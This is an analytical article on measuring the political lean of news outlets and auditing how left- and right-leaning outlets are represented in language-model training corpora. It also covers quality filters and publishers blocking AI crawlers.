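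Yang and colleagues warn that an audience score of zero is not necessarily neutral. In their data, the average Democrat shared links to 74.9 different domains and the average Republican to 54.5. A domain that got an average share of attention from each party would therefore score (54.5 − 74.9) / (54.5 + 74.9), or about −0.16. CNN, at −0.13, leans left if the centre is zero, but very slightly right if the centre is the average domain's score.

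Ratings also change over time. According to *Shifting Polarization and Twitter News Influencers between two U.S. Presidential Elections* (2021), AllSides classified CNN's website as centre in 2016 and left-leaning in 2020. A training corpus may contain CNN articles from both years, but a current list gives them all the same label. Wenzel Neves and colleagues cite research suggesting that most outlets' ratings are stable, although they accept that a new owner or editor can change an outlet. An audit could match each article to the outlet's rating when it was published, if the rating organisation keeps dated records.

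### Readers, citations and text

Researchers sometimes treat an audience score as a description of an outlet's content. *Political Discourse on Social Media* (2018), for example, interprets a high Facebook score as a conservative lean in an outlet's coverage, although the scores' creators had cautioned against that interpretation.

A local news site's score may differ greatly from the political slant of its reporting. Yang and colleagues give wickedlocal.com, a local news site for the Boston area, a score of −0.39, meaning that Democrats were more than twice as likely as Republicans to share it. That score is well to the left of CNN's. The site's readers live mostly in Massachusetts, a heavily Democratic state, so it could get this score even if it reported only school closures and road works. News9.com, a local site in Oklahoma City, scores +0.30, and its location may also explain its score.

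People also share articles to criticise them, and *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (2022) notes that the scores cannot distinguish these shares from supportive ones. If many Democrats posted Fox News links to criticise them, Fox News would look more centrist than if only its supporters shared it.

Audience scores are a reasonable substitute for text scores among large political outlets. Audience and text matched closely for the ten publishers that Haider and colleagues studied, and Gentzkow and Shapiro found that newspapers adapt their language to their readers. The case is weaker for local, sports and specialist sites, and a web corpus contains many of them.

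Methods based on text infer politics from something easier to count, and that inference can also go wrong. For example, reporters may cite a think tank for practical reasons, such as how promptly it answers the telephone. Groseclose and Milyo's model can account for some of these reasons. If promptness makes both politicians and reporters cite a think tank more, the term *aⱼ* captures that general popularity. Groseclose and Milyo also used speeches in Congress to determine each group's position, so they did not have to label any group as liberal or conservative themselves.

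The difficulty remains if a practical reason for citing a group affects reporters more than politicians. In the two-group example from the previous section, the logarithm of the ratio of left to right citations was −2 + 0.04*x*. Suppose reporters cite the left-leaning group one and a half times as often as politicians with the same views would, because its experts are easier to reach. This adds 0.41 to the logarithm and about 10 points to the score, so a newspaper that belongs at 50 appears at 60. The score could also shift the other way if the right-leaning group had the better press office. Researchers cannot tell from citation counts alone whether reporters cite a group because it is convenient or because they sympathize with it.

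### One score covers many topics and kinds of article

An outlet may lean strongly on one subject and hardly at all on another. Haider and colleagues found that the *New York Times* leaned left on the environment but was fairly neutral on technology, while Fox News leaned right on both. The *Wall Street Journal*, which many people consider conservative, had the most neutral average of the ten publishers. Haider and colleagues attribute this largely to its many articles on business and the economy, which tend to be less partisan than political stories. If the newspaper published half as many business articles, its average could move away from the centre even if its political coverage stayed the same.

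News and opinion pages differ as well, and a single score combines them. Scoring them separately requires labeling each article, and even trained readers disagree about which is which. Haider and colleagues asked three doctoral students in communication to classify 50 articles as news reports, news analysis or opinion. Their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Labels for news and opinion therefore add information, but also some error.

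An outlet's average rating can also make an audit inaccurate if a crawler collects a newspaper's free local stories but misses the opinion columns behind its paywall. The rating would then not match the text in the corpus, and adding more articles with the same imbalance would not fix the mismatch.

### Choosing stories and framing them

Outlets can favour a side through the stories they choose or how they tell them. Haider and colleagues call these selection bias and framing bias. As an example of selection, they cite the ten front-page articles that the *New York Times* ran about Hillary Clinton's private email server in the eight days before the 2016 election. Even neutral articles would have directed readers' attention to one candidate's problem. Framing includes the facts, context and words a journalist uses within a story.

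The distinction between framing and selection is hard to apply consistently. For example, a report that covers inflation but leaves out rising employment both selects one fact over another and frames the economy negatively. Haider and colleagues therefore do not assign a bias score. They record topic, lean and tone separately, and label individual sentences as well as whole articles.

Their data show why the separation matters. Breitbart, and to a lesser extent Fox News, covered immigration policy considerably more than CNN or the *Guardian* did. Together, the ten publishers ran more than four times as many articles on the presidential horse race as on all policy topics combined. Left-leaning publishers mentioned Republicans more than right-leaning ones did, which is consistent with partisan outlets putting much of their effort into criticising the other side. Counting party names would therefore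 be a misleading way to judge an outlet's lean.

Even a single article's lean score can partly reflect topic selection. Haider and colleagues report that GPT-4o tends to rate articles supporting social justice movements as Democratic-leaning even if they mention neither party, because people associate those causes with Democrats. A panel that reads a homepage probably responds to both selection and framing. The resulting rating is adequate for describing the outlet as a whole, but an auditor cannot use it to determine whether the corpus contains more articles about immigration or more hostile language about immigrants.

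### Lean, accuracy and critics on both sides

Rating organisations sometimes mix lean and accuracy in a single set of labels. *Echo Chambers on Social Media* (2020) found that Media Bias/Fact Check labelled many unreliable outlets "questionable" or "conspiracy" instead of giving them a lean, even though its written descriptions often mentioned an extreme one. The researchers assigned a lean to 468 of these outlets by hand, which brought their total to 2,190. They would have lost about a fifth of the outlets, many of them at the extremes, if they had used only the labels.

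Quality ratings can also reflect political lean. Lin and colleagues' combined quality score includes measures of how unbiased an outlet is, so a partisan outlet can lose points for its lean as well as for its errors. They acknowledge that any bias shared by all the ratings they combined would remain in the score.

A conservative critic could argue that journalists and fact-checkers lean left and mistake their own views for the centre. Some evidence fits this criticism. Wenzel Neves and colleagues compared Media Bias/Fact Check's factuality ratings of American outlets with how much people said they trusted those outlets in a YouGov survey. The correlation was 0.72 for Democrats and −0.47 for Republicans, though the Republican figure was not statistically significant. The raters may share Democrats' assumptions, or Republicans may trust outlets that make more errors, and the correlations are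 consistent with both explanations. The correlation for independents was 0.77, which suggests that the ratings do not simply reproduce Democratic opinion.

A critic on the left could object to placing the centre halfway between the parties. If one party denies a well-supported finding, an accurate report will seem to favour the other party, and an outlet can look more neutral by giving the denial equal space. Haider and colleagues acknowledge this false balance and say that their method cannot detect it within an article. The usual reply is that a lean score gives only a position and does not imply that the centre is correct. This is sound as long as users of the ratings do not treat "centre" as a mark of quality, which is what happens when a score rewards unbiasedness.

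The ratings do not consistently favour one side. In the examples Lin and colleagues published, Media Bias/Fact Check gave the progressive site Common Dreams 0.75 for quality and Breitbart 0.50. The professional fact-checkers gave Common Dreams 0.03 and Breitbart 0.18. Someone could cite the first pair to argue that raters favour the left, or the second to argue the opposite.

*Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search* uses both NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites on nine journalistic criteria, and Media Bias/Fact Check, so that no single organisation's definition determines the result.

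### From the outlet to the article

Researchers often need thousands of labelled articles to train a classifier, and giving every article its outlet's label is much cheaper than paying people to read them. *Analyzing Political Bias and Unfairness in News Articles* (2020) did this with articles collected through AllSides and outlet labels from Ad Fontes Media. It labelled an outlet neutral even if Ad Fontes Media described it as skewing left or right, so only the more partisan outlets counted as biased.

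Braghieri and colleagues found that only about 30 percent of the variation in articles' slant was between outlets. Even a perfect outlet rating can therefore correlate with the slant of individual articles at no more than √0.30, or about 0.55. If a left-leaning and a right-leaning newspaper both print the same news agency report, a classifier trained on outlet ratings gets identical text with opposite labels. Lin and colleagues note that low-quality sites also often reproduce reports from agencies such as the Associated Press, so the same problem affects factuality labels.

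A classifier can also get the correct label for the wrong reason. Suppose every article from the invented *Prairie Ledger* is labeled right-leaning and ends with "Ledger staff report". The classifier can learn to associate that phrase with the right-leaning label without learning anything about taxes or immigration. Datelines, regional spellings, abbreviations and regular columnists' names can all provide similar clues.

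Testing the classifier on new articles from the same outlets will not reveal whether it has learned to recognise publishers instead of political lean, because those articles contain the same clues. A better test is to leave some outlets out of training entirely and then check the classifier on their articles. A large drop in accuracy would suggest that it had learned to recognise publishers. Removing names and standard phrases helps, but house style can survive in sentence length and word choice. The safest check is to use articles that people have labelled individually, ideally with left and right articles from the same outlet.

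### Ratings produced by language models

Existing lists leave out many news sites. *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* had audience scores for only 2,584 of the 11,902 domains it classified as news. Some researchers have therefore asked language models to rate the missing sites.

Hernandes and Corsi (2024), in *LLMs Left, right, and center*, gave a late-2023 version of GPT-4 only the web addresses of 5,877 sources that Media Bias/Fact Check had rated. The model, which had no internet access, had to place each source on a seven-point scale from far left to far right or decline to answer. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.89 with Media Bias/Fact Check's. Hernandes and Corsi report this figure for all 5,877 sources, but the correlation can include only the 1,975 that GPT-4 rated.

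GPT-4 was less likely to rate obscure sites and sites that the editors considered centrist, so using only the outlets it rated would make the news look more polarised than it does in the editors' list. The high overall correlation is also weak evidence that GPT-4 can make finer distinctions. Among outlets that the editors placed on the left or far left, GPT-4's ratings correlated with theirs at only 0.12, compared with 0.43 for the right and far right. A narrower range of ratings normally lowers a correlation, but the gap between the two sides suggests that GPT-4 was particularly poor at judging how far left an outlet was. On average, it placed outlets slightly further left than the editors did, by 0.08 of a step.

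Outlet ratings are practical partly because rating a minority of sources can cover most of the content. *Auditing Google's Search Algorithm* (2024) used Media Bias/Fact Check ratings for 951 of the 3,082 British and American sources in its search results, and GPT-4o ratings for another 307. Together, these ratings covered 41 percent of the sources but 72 percent of the results, because the rated sources appeared more often. Most of the Brazilian sources had no Media Bias/Fact Check rating, and the study left Brazil out of this part of its analysis.

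Wenzel Neves and colleagues asked three downloadable models, Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B and GPT-OSS 120B, to rate 27 American and 20 German outlets, and compared the answers with ratings from editors and the public. They used 22,560 prompts, varying the wording and asking in both English and German. For the lean of American outlets, the models' ratings correlated with Media Bias/Fact Check's at 0.83 to 0.85, with Democrats' at 0.72 to 0.76 and with Republicans' at 0.67 to 0.70. Media Bias/Fact Check's own ratings were also closer to Democrats' than to Republicans', so the researchers suggest that the models may resemble left-leaning respondents because they resemble the editors, not because they lean left themselves.

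The models may also have memorised the experts' ratings. GPT-OSS's explanations of its answers mention Media Bias/Fact Check 88 times and AllSides 45 times. These mentions don't show that it memorised the organisations' ratings, and Mixtral may have been trained on the ratings even though its explanations mention neither organisation. If the models did memorise the ratings, their agreement with the experts is not independent evidence that the experts are right.

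Memory becomes a more serious problem when researchers use a language model to audit training data like its own, because the model may have learned the same skew it is supposed to measure. Suppose the web text used to train a model routinely describes centre-left newspapers as neutral and centre-right newspapers as conservative. The model learns these descriptions, so when it rates the outlets in a similar corpus, it puts the centre-left newspapers in the centre. The audit then finds less left-leaning material than a politically mixed panel would. If the web text had the opposite skew, the audit would miss right-leaning material instead.

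Showing the model an article without its publisher's name reduces its reliance on reputation, but the model still judges the article by a sense of neutrality learned from its training data, so its scores must be compared with those of human readers. In the test by Haider and colleagues, GPT-4o's lean scores for 50 articles correlated with those of the three doctoral students at 0.80 on average, while the students' scores correlated with each other at 0.76. Haider and colleagues could not rule out a bias in both the model and the students. A stronger check would use readers from across the political spectrum and report the model's errors on left-leaning and right-leaning articles separately, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average.

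## Counting rated outlets in training corpora

Auditors can measure the balance of news outlets in a training corpus without reading any of the text. They need a web address for each document and a list of rated outlets, and they work in four steps.

1. Take the address stored with a document, for example a page on edition.cnn.com.
2. Reduce it to the root domain, the part of the address that its owner registered, which here is cnn.com.
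3. Look up the root domain in the list and give the document the outlet's rating.
4. Add up the documents or tokens for each rating and divide by a total.

Reducing each web address to its root domain is harder than it looks. A program that kept only the last two parts of each address would turn bbc.co.uk into co.uk and merge thousands of British sites. Dodge and colleagues therefore used TLDExtract, software that uses a list of such endings. Even a correct root domain can cover several publishers. ABC News publishes at abcnews.go.com, and ESPN used to publish at espn.go.com, so both become go.com. Outlets also change their addresses. HuffPost used to publish at huffingtonpost.com, so a list with only its current address misses its older articles.

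These details can affect large amounts of text. Both go.com and huffingtonpost.com are among the ten largest domains in OpenWebText, an open replica of the training data for OpenAI's GPT-2, according to Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*

### The list, the unit and the denominator

The ten largest domains supply about 802,000 documents, roughly a tenth of OpenWebText. Five of them (the BBC, the *Guardian*, Reuters, the CBC and the *Daily Mail*) belong to British or Canadian organisations and supply about 435,000 of those documents. An auditor with a list of only American outlets would therefore miss more than half of the documents from these ten domains. The political mix of the outlets on a list also affects an audit's results. Media Bias/Fact Check's sources are slightly right of centre on average, while most of the outlets that Ceron and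 colleagues used count as left-leaning.

A corpus can appear to lean one way when counted by documents and the other way when counted by tokens. Suppose it contains 1,000 400-token reports from the invented *Prairie Ledger*, which leans right, and 250 3,200-token essays from a left-leaning magazine. The *Ledger* supplies 80 percent of the documents, but the magazine supplies 67 percent of the tokens. The token count is closer to what matters in training, because the model makes a prediction at every token.

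An auditor can measure left-leaning outlets' share of the whole corpus or their share of the documents from left- and right-leaning outlets. If *L* documents come from left-leaning outlets, *R* from right-leaning outlets and *N* is the total number of documents in the corpus, the first share is *L*/*N* and the second is *L*/(*L* + *R*). In a corpus of one million documents, with 900 from left-leaning outlets and 100 from right-leaning ones, the first is 0.09 percent and the second is 90 percent. Someone who sees only the second figure may greatly overestimate how much partisan news the corpus contains.

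### Early counts of websites

The first audits ranked websites by size without rating their politics. Dodge and colleagues found that patents.google.com supplied more tokens to C4 than any other website. The top 25 also included newspapers, Wikipedia, several scientific publishers and a stock-advice site. They estimated from a sample of 175,000 addresses that servers in the United States host 51.3 percent of C4's pages, although a server's location only roughly indicates where the author lives.

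They also counted positive and negative words in paragraphs that mention "Jewish" or "Arab". Across C4, 73.2 percent of these words were positive for "Jewish" and 65.7 percent for "Arab", a gap of 7.5 percentage points. The gap was 4.5 points in *New York Times* articles, and there was none in Al Jazeera articles. This is direct evidence that a different mix of news sources would change the associations in a corpus, although the difference measured here is not between left and right.

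In 2023 the *Washington Post* published a ranking of the sites in C4, which two of its journalists describe in Storybench's *How The Washington Post uncovered the sources*. They first planned to categorise the 1,000 largest domains by hand, but found that these held only 8 percent of the tokens. They then obtained the full list of 15.7 million domains, merged the mobile and language versions of each site, and ranked the sites by tokens. Similarweb, a web analytics company, had categories for about two-thirds of the domains. Many of the others were no longer online.

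C4 includes so many small sites that a list of rated outlets can cover only part of it. Even if a rating organisation had scored all of the 1,000 largest domains, 92 percent of the tokens would have no rating, although much of that text isn't news.

OpenWebText is much more concentrated. Gururangan and colleagues found that 1 percent of its 311,000 domains supply 75 percent of its documents, and that its most common sites include many large British and American news outlets. The corpus consists of pages that people linked to in Reddit posts with at least three upvotes. In 2016, 43 percent of Reddit's users described themselves as liberal and 19 percent as conservative, so their links may have favoured left-leaning outlets. Gururangan and colleagues did not measure this.

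A study by the publisher Ziff Davis compared corpora that developers had curated to different degrees. Price (2024), in *AI developers favor premium media content for training*, reports that major media companies supplied about 0.44 percent of Common Crawl but 12.04 percent of OpenWebText2, a later collection also built from Reddit links. The second share is about 27 times larger. Both Ziff Davis and Price's employer, a publishers' trade body, have an interest in showing that AI companies depend on publishers' work. Price concludes that developers deliberately select reputable sources, but Reddit users chose the links in OpenWebText2, and the developers only decided to use them.

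Researchers can measure how filtering affects a single outlet by dividing its share of the filtered corpus by its share of the raw crawl. A result above 1 means that filtering increased the outlet's share. Hagar and Bandy published domain statistics for 96 Common Crawl snapshots, which provide the raw-crawl figures.

### Which newspapers a quality filter favours

Some developers use a classifier to decide which web pages are good enough to keep. OpenAI did this for GPT-3, and Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt its filter from the published description. They trained the classifier to distinguish a reference collection from ordinary web pages. The reference collection contained 80 million words each from OpenWebText, Wikipedia and a large set of books, and the ordinary pages contained 240 million words from Common Crawl. The classifier gives each page a score between 0 and 1:

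1 / (1 + exp(−(*b₀* + Σ *bⱼxⱼ*)))

Here *xⱼ* measures how often word or phrase *j* appears on the page, and *bⱼ* is positive if *j* is more typical of the reference collection. The classifier correctly sorted 91.7 percent of the test documents.

Much of OpenWebText is mainstream news, so the filter is likely to favour similar writing. To find out whose writing it favoured, Gururangan and colleagues used it to score 910,000 articles from the student newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. They chose student newspapers because they could link each one to a place. The articles scored lower than professional news. Among the student newspapers, those from larger schools and from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas scored higher. In a regression on 968 schools, a school in an entirely rural county scored 6.9 percentage points lower than an otherwise similar school in an entirely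 urban one. All the factors together explained only 14 percent of the variation in scores.

Student newspapers from schools in Democratic-leaning counties also tended to score higher. This is a simple correlation, and the main regression leaves out how counties voted. Democratic counties are often urban and have many college graduates, which may explain the difference. A filter with no political rule could still put newspapers from Republican areas at a disadvantage. Testing this would require scores for professional newspapers on the left and right, because student newspapers are only an indirect substitute.

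The filter also gave political subjects higher scores. After Gururangan and colleagues controlled for length and pronoun use, student opinion articles entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than articles about food. A corpus filtered this way would probably contain proportionally more political text than the raw web.

Gururangan and colleagues used the filter to score 9,900 articles from outlets with high factuality ratings and 7,700 from outlets with low ones, and found no statistically significant difference between the two sets of scores. The filter could therefore accept an unreliable partisan site as readily as a careful newspaper if their writing styles were similar. Many newer corpora use different filters, so these results may not apply to them.

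### Left-leaning and right-leaning outlets in three corpora

Ceron and colleagues added political ratings to this kind of count. They sampled documents from RefinedWeb and from two corpora used for Olmo 3, Dolma3 (its main pretraining corpus) and Dolmino3 (the more selective collection used after it). They matched the documents' root domains to 94 popular American outlets, 74 of which they had labelled left-leaning and 20 right-leaning. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures.

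| Corpus | From left-leaning outlets | From right-leaning outlets | Left share of matched documents | Average documents per left outlet ÷ average per right outlet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefinedWeb | 1.34% | 0.22% | 85.9% | 1.6 |
| Dolma3 | 1.09% | 0.20% | 84.6% | 1.5 |
| Dolmino3 | 0.10% | 0.02% | 79.9% | 1.1 |

Left-leaning outlets supply several times as many documents as right-leaning ones in all three corpora. But the counts are small, especially for Dolmino3, where only about 230 of the 188,107 sampled documents come from the 94 outlets.

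These 94 outlets also cannot account for most of the political text in the two Olmo 3 corpora. Ceron and colleagues' classifier labelled 9,230 of the sampled Dolmino3 documents as left or right. Even if that count included every document from the outlets, they would have supplied less than 3 percent of it. The same calculation gives a maximum of just over a fifth for Dolma3 and about 35 percent for RefinedWeb. The rest must come from other sites, which could include foreign and local news, blogs and campaign groups.

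### How much of the imbalance is already in the list

Of the 94 outlets, 78.7 percent have a left-leaning label. If every outlet supplied the same number of documents, the left share would be 78.7 percent in any corpus, however its developers had selected the pages. The ratio of left to right documents is the product of two factors:

*L*/*R* = (number of left outlets / number of right outlets) × (average documents per left outlet / average documents per right outlet)

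For RefinedWeb, this is 6.1 = 3.7 × 1.65. The first factor depends only on the list, so it is the same for every corpus. The second, in the last column of the table, depends on how many documents the corpus contains from each outlet. The average left-leaning outlet contributes about one and a half times as many documents as the average right-leaning outlet in RefinedWeb and Dolma3, and almost the same number in Dolmino3.

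Ceron and colleagues report that the excess of left-leaning documents is statistically significant in all three corpora. They drew 1,000 new samples of root domains, with replacement, and recounted the documents each time. Resampling whole domains is sensible because articles from one outlet are not independent. But their test checks only whether left-leaning outlets supply more documents in total, which they usually will when almost four-fifths of the outlets on the list are left-leaning. A stricter test would check whether the left share of documents is higher than 78.7 percent, the left share of outlets. With only 20 right-leaning outlets, a few large sites could determine the result.

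The imbalance is real even if it reflects the composition of the list. If most popular American outlets publish more left-leaning than right-leaning articles, a corpus that copies all of them will contain more text from such outlets for a model to train on. The important question is whether the ratio of 74 to 20 fairly describes the American news market or results from the labelling rule.

The articles provide some support for a real difference. Human annotators labelled 1,148 of them left and 627 right, so 65 percent of the articles with a lean were on the left. However, the majority rule that Ceron and colleagues used to label outlets can turn a modest difference among articles into a large one among outlets. The collection has about 47 articles per outlet, of which about 19 have a left or right label. If each of these 19 articles had a 65 percent chance of being left at every outlet, the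 binomial formula gives each outlet a 91 percent chance of a left majority. The rule would then label about 85 of the 94 outlets left-leaning and 9 right-leaning. The real split is less extreme because outlets differ and some clearly lean right.

Other choices also affected the labels. An outlet with equal numbers of left and right articles counts as right-leaning, which slightly favours the right. When labelling outlets, Ceron and colleagues ignored only articles scoring exactly 4 on the seven-point scale, although elsewhere they treat scores from 3.5 to 4.5 as neutral. Articles with almost no lean therefore appear to have helped decide some labels. The list also lacks the Daily Wire, a conservative site, and the *Wall Street Journal*, which are among the outlets missing from the original collection of articles.

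Even if every outlet were labeled correctly, classifying documents by outlet would overstate the ratio of left to right articles. Suppose left-leaning outlets publish 30 percent left articles, 10 percent right and 60 percent neutral, and right-leaning outlets publish the reverse. In RefinedWeb, where 85.9 percent of the matched documents come from left-leaning outlets, there would then be about 2.1 left articles for every right one, while the outlet labels give a ratio of 6.1. The lower figure is closer to the 2.3 that Ceron and colleagues' classifier found across all the documents they sampled from RefinedWeb, although many of those aren't news.

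It is also unclear which documents Ceron and colleagues counted. In the main text, they call the outlet count "classifier-free". In the appendix, however, they say first that they restricted the analysis to documents their classifier had labelled left or right, and then that they estimated the shares over all documents, including neutral ones. They may have counted every document from a rated outlet, or they may have counted only those labelled left or right and divided by all the documents in the sample.

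Under the second interpretation, the 94 outlets would supply about 35 percent of RefinedWeb's left and right documents. About 40 percent of the human-labelled articles from these outlets were left or right. If that proportion also held in RefinedWeb, the outlets would supply nearly 4 percent of all its documents. That seems high for so few sites, since the 1,000 largest domains in C4 hold only 8 percent of its tokens. This makes the first interpretation more plausible but doesn't settle the matter, because it compares documents in one corpus with tokens in another.

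If the classifier selected the documents, its errors could affect both the outlet count and the other evidence, so the count would not be an independent check. The classifier found 59 percent of left-leaning news articles and 75 percent of right-leaning ones, so using it to select documents would probably make the left share too low.

### What domain counts miss

An auditor who identifies outlets by web address will miss articles that appear on other sites, such as forums and personal blogs. Removing duplicates can worsen this undercount if the copy kept is on an unrated site. The undercount can be large. For Chinese state media, most of the matching text that researchers found in a training corpus was outside known news domains.

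The reverse error is to count text that has little to do with its domain's rating, such as recipes. An auditor could use the full URL to exclude sections such as cooking and sport, but a count by root domain ignores the rest of the address.

Ratings can also miss small outlets. A county newspaper may have only a few hundred pages in a corpus and no rating on any list, but thousands of such newspapers together could supply a lot of text. Their politics may differ from those of the large national outlets that rating organisations score first. Extremist sites can also be too small or too short-lived to get a rating. Common Crawl does not exclude them for their content and, according to Mozilla Foundation's *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, deliberately leaves hate speech in its archive so that researchers can study it. Developers' filters then determine whether such pages reach a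 model.

The method does not work on a corpus without web addresses, so Ceron and colleagues had to leave out the Pile, a large open corpus used to train the Pythia models, and the two post-training datasets for Olmo 3. The omission matters because the post-training datasets are the most skewed to the left. When a corpus lacks addresses, researchers have to examine the text itself.

Reading the text can also reveal differences between topics that one label per outlet would hide. *From Data to Model in Bias* (2026) used language models to judge the lean of C4 text on 15 political topics. The text leaned clearly left on social and cultural topics such as abortion and gender equality but was fairly balanced on economic ones.

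A domain count describes a corpus collected at a particular time. C4 dates from before news publishers began to block AI crawlers, so its mix of outlets may differ considerably from that of a corpus collected today.

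## Which outlets block AI crawlers or sell their archives

Since 2023, many news organisations have blocked AI crawlers from their sites, and some have sold AI companies access to their articles. If one side's outlets do either more often than the other side's, newer corpora will have a different political mix from older ones.

### How publishers block a crawler

To block a crawler, a publisher usually names it in the site's robots.txt file and lists the parts of the site it should not visit. Two lines are enough to close a whole site to GPTBot, which collects training text for OpenAI:

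```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

OpenAI announced in August 2023 that its crawler, GPTBot, would follow websites' rules against crawling, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the share of sites blocking it rose from then on. By September 2025, 10.6 percent of the million most visited websites and 25.2 percent of the top thousand blocked GPTBot completely. Of the same million, 9.5 percent blocked Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot. Blocking is much more common among large news sites, and only nine of the 50 biggest allow CCBot, according to Press Gazette's *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training*.

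A robots.txt file is a request that a crawler can ignore, though Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite tests in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed it. As Brookings' *The case for consent in the AI data gold rush* explains, a publisher can use the file to tell a crawler whether it may enter a site, but not what the crawler's owner may do with the text. AI companies partly make up for this by running separate crawlers for separate purposes. For example, GPTBot collects training text, and ChatGPT-User fetches a page in response to a user's question.

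Many publishers treat AI companies' training crawlers and search crawlers differently. Zhu (2026), in *Selective Participation in the AI Data Commons*, studied 9,611 news and media publishers. Restrictions on training crawlers were more common than restrictions on the same companies' search crawlers, by 18 percentage points among publishers with high factuality ratings and by 4 points among those with low ratings. A study of search crawlers can therefore give a misleading picture of training data.

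Blocking a crawler does not delete the pages it has already copied. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that more than 20 percent of the pre-2024 tokens in FineWeb-Edu, the part of FineWeb that a classifier scored as educational, came from sites that now block CCBot from the same pages. Publishers have also started to demand deletion. *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026) describes a legal letter from an American trade body and a public registry of site owners who have opted out of Common Crawl. The registry includes the *Guardian* and the *Washington Post*, but also News Corp, which owns the right-leaning *New York Post*.

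### Blocking rates under two ratings

If left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning outlets all blocked crawlers at the same rate, a corpus would lose news text but keep its political mix. The mix changes only if the rates differ. Let *s*₉ be the share of news text that group *g* supplied before blocking, and *b*₉ the proportion of its text that blocking removes. The group's new share is

*s*₉(1 − *b*₉) / Σₕ *s*ₕ(1 − *b*ₕ)

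where the sum runs over all the groups.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti measured blocking rates in two samples. The first was 3,668 outlets rated by Media Bias/Fact Check, whose editors judge an outlet's content. The second was about 15,200 domains with audience scores from Robertson and colleagues, which compare how often Democrats and Republicans share a site's links. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti called a domain hyperpartisan if its score was at least 0.5 above or below zero, and balanced otherwise.

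| Rating | Group | Sites blocking GPTBot |
|---|---|---|
| Media Bias/Fact Check, lean | Neutral | 58.0% |
| | Left-leaning | 19.6% |
| | Right-leaning | 4.1% |
| Media Bias/Fact Check, factuality | High | 55.4% |
| | Mixed | 8.4% |
| | Low | 3.7% |
| Audience score | Balanced | 18.5% |
| | Hyperpartisan left | 7.3% |
| | Hyperpartisan right | 7.0% |

Of the 3,668 outlets, 34.2 percent blocked GPTBot. Outlets in the middle block most often under both the editors' ratings and the audience scores. Left-leaning outlets are almost five times as likely to block as right-leaning ones under the editors' ratings, but about equally likely under the audience scores.

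The predicted effect of blocking on a corpus depends on which rating is used. Suppose 30 percent of the corpus's news tokens are left, 50 percent neutral and 20 percent right, a left-to-right ratio of 1.5. With the first set of rates, blocking changes the mix to about 37 percent left, 33 percent neutral and 30 percent right, and the ratio falls to 1.26. With the audience-based rates, the mix becomes 32 percent left, 47 percent neutral and 21 percent right, and the ratio stays at 1.5.

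### Why the gap between left and right disappears

A mainstream newspaper that editors place on the left can count as balanced when researchers rate it by its audience. Under the audience rating, a site counts as balanced unless one party's supporters are at least three times as likely as the other's to share it. CNN, for example, falls well inside the balanced group.

An invented example shows how this can hide a difference. Suppose eight of ten centre-left newspapers block GPTBot, three of ten centre-right newspapers do, and none of the ten activist sites on each side do. If editors label every outlet left or right, 40 percent of left outlets and 15 percent of right ones block the crawler. If all 20 newspapers have audience scores within 0.5 of zero, 55 percent of balanced outlets block it and no hyperpartisan ones do. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's audience result therefore does not contradict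 their other one, because it compares only the far ends of the scale, not moderately left sites with moderately right ones.

The two samples also contain different kinds of site. Media Bias/Fact Check mainly rates news and political sources, while the audience scores cover any site that Twitter users shared often enough. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti took five million sentences from each audience group in FineWeb and looked for pairs of words that occur together unusually often in hyperpartisan text. On the left they found "women" with "abortion" and "union" with "workers", but also "student" with "Yale" and "grants" with "NIH", the American medical research agency. On the right they found "pro" with "life", but also "Jesus" with "God". These pairs suggest that many of the hyperpartisan domains belong to universities, churches and religious groups, whose reasons for blocking or allowing crawlers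 may be very different from a newspaper's.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also do not define their groups, so it is unclear which outlets count as neutral under the editors' ratings. If the three groups cover all 3,668 outlets, the overall blocking rate of 34.2 percent implies that 38 to 56 percent of them are neutral. Media Bias/Fact Check's own middle category is smaller, at 29.2 percent of the 8,082 rated domains studied in *LLMs as Gatekeepers* (Zhou, Proserpio and Goli, 2026). The neutral group may therefore include some outlets that the editors call Left-Center or Right-Center. If it includes many Left-Center newspapers, the 19.6 percent rate for left-leaning outlets omits some of the left-leaning sites most likely to block.

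If left-leaning outlets do block AI crawlers more often than right-leaning ones, the cause may not be political. A Reuters Institute study found that 48 percent of leading news sites blocked OpenAI's crawlers at the end of 2023, rising to 57 percent among sites belonging to print publications, according to Nieman Lab's *Most big legacy news publishers across 10 countries are blocking OpenAI's crawlers* (2024). Established newspapers have archives to protect and lawyers to advise them. If the right-leaning outlets on a list are more often small websites, they will block less often regardless of their politics.

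The share of outlets that block AI crawlers differs just as steeply by factuality rating, and other studies confirm this. Zhu found that 47 percent of publishers with high factuality ratings restricted at least one AI crawler, compared with 8 percent of those with low ratings. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) reports that the share of reputable news sites blocking AI crawlers rose from 23 percent in September 2023 to nearly 60 percent in May 2025. Reputable sites blocked an average of 15.5 AI crawlers each, compared with fewer than one for misinformation sites. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti did not compare left-leaning and right-leaning outlets of similar size, type and factuality, so their study cannot separate the effect of lean from that of reliability.

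Zhou and colleagues found some evidence that blocking shifts the available news to the right. They averaged outlets' Media Bias/Fact Check scores, weighted by each outlet's search traffic in 2022, before most of the blocking, and recalculated the average as outlets blocked crawlers. The average moved to the right for ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search service, but stayed roughly flat for Google's Gemini. They counted blocks on search and retrieval crawlers and deliberately left out training crawlers such as GPTBot, so their result concerns the news a chatbot can look up, which may differ from the news it was trained on.

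### FineWeb in 2020 and 2025

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also compared FineWeb releases from 2020 and 2025, each with more than 170 billion tokens, to check whether the mix of text had changed.

| Rating | Group | 2020 share | 2025 share | Relative change they report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media Bias/Fact Check | High factuality | 0.46% | 0.26% | −41.3% |
| | Hyperpartisan right | 19.3% | 24.8% | +28.8% |
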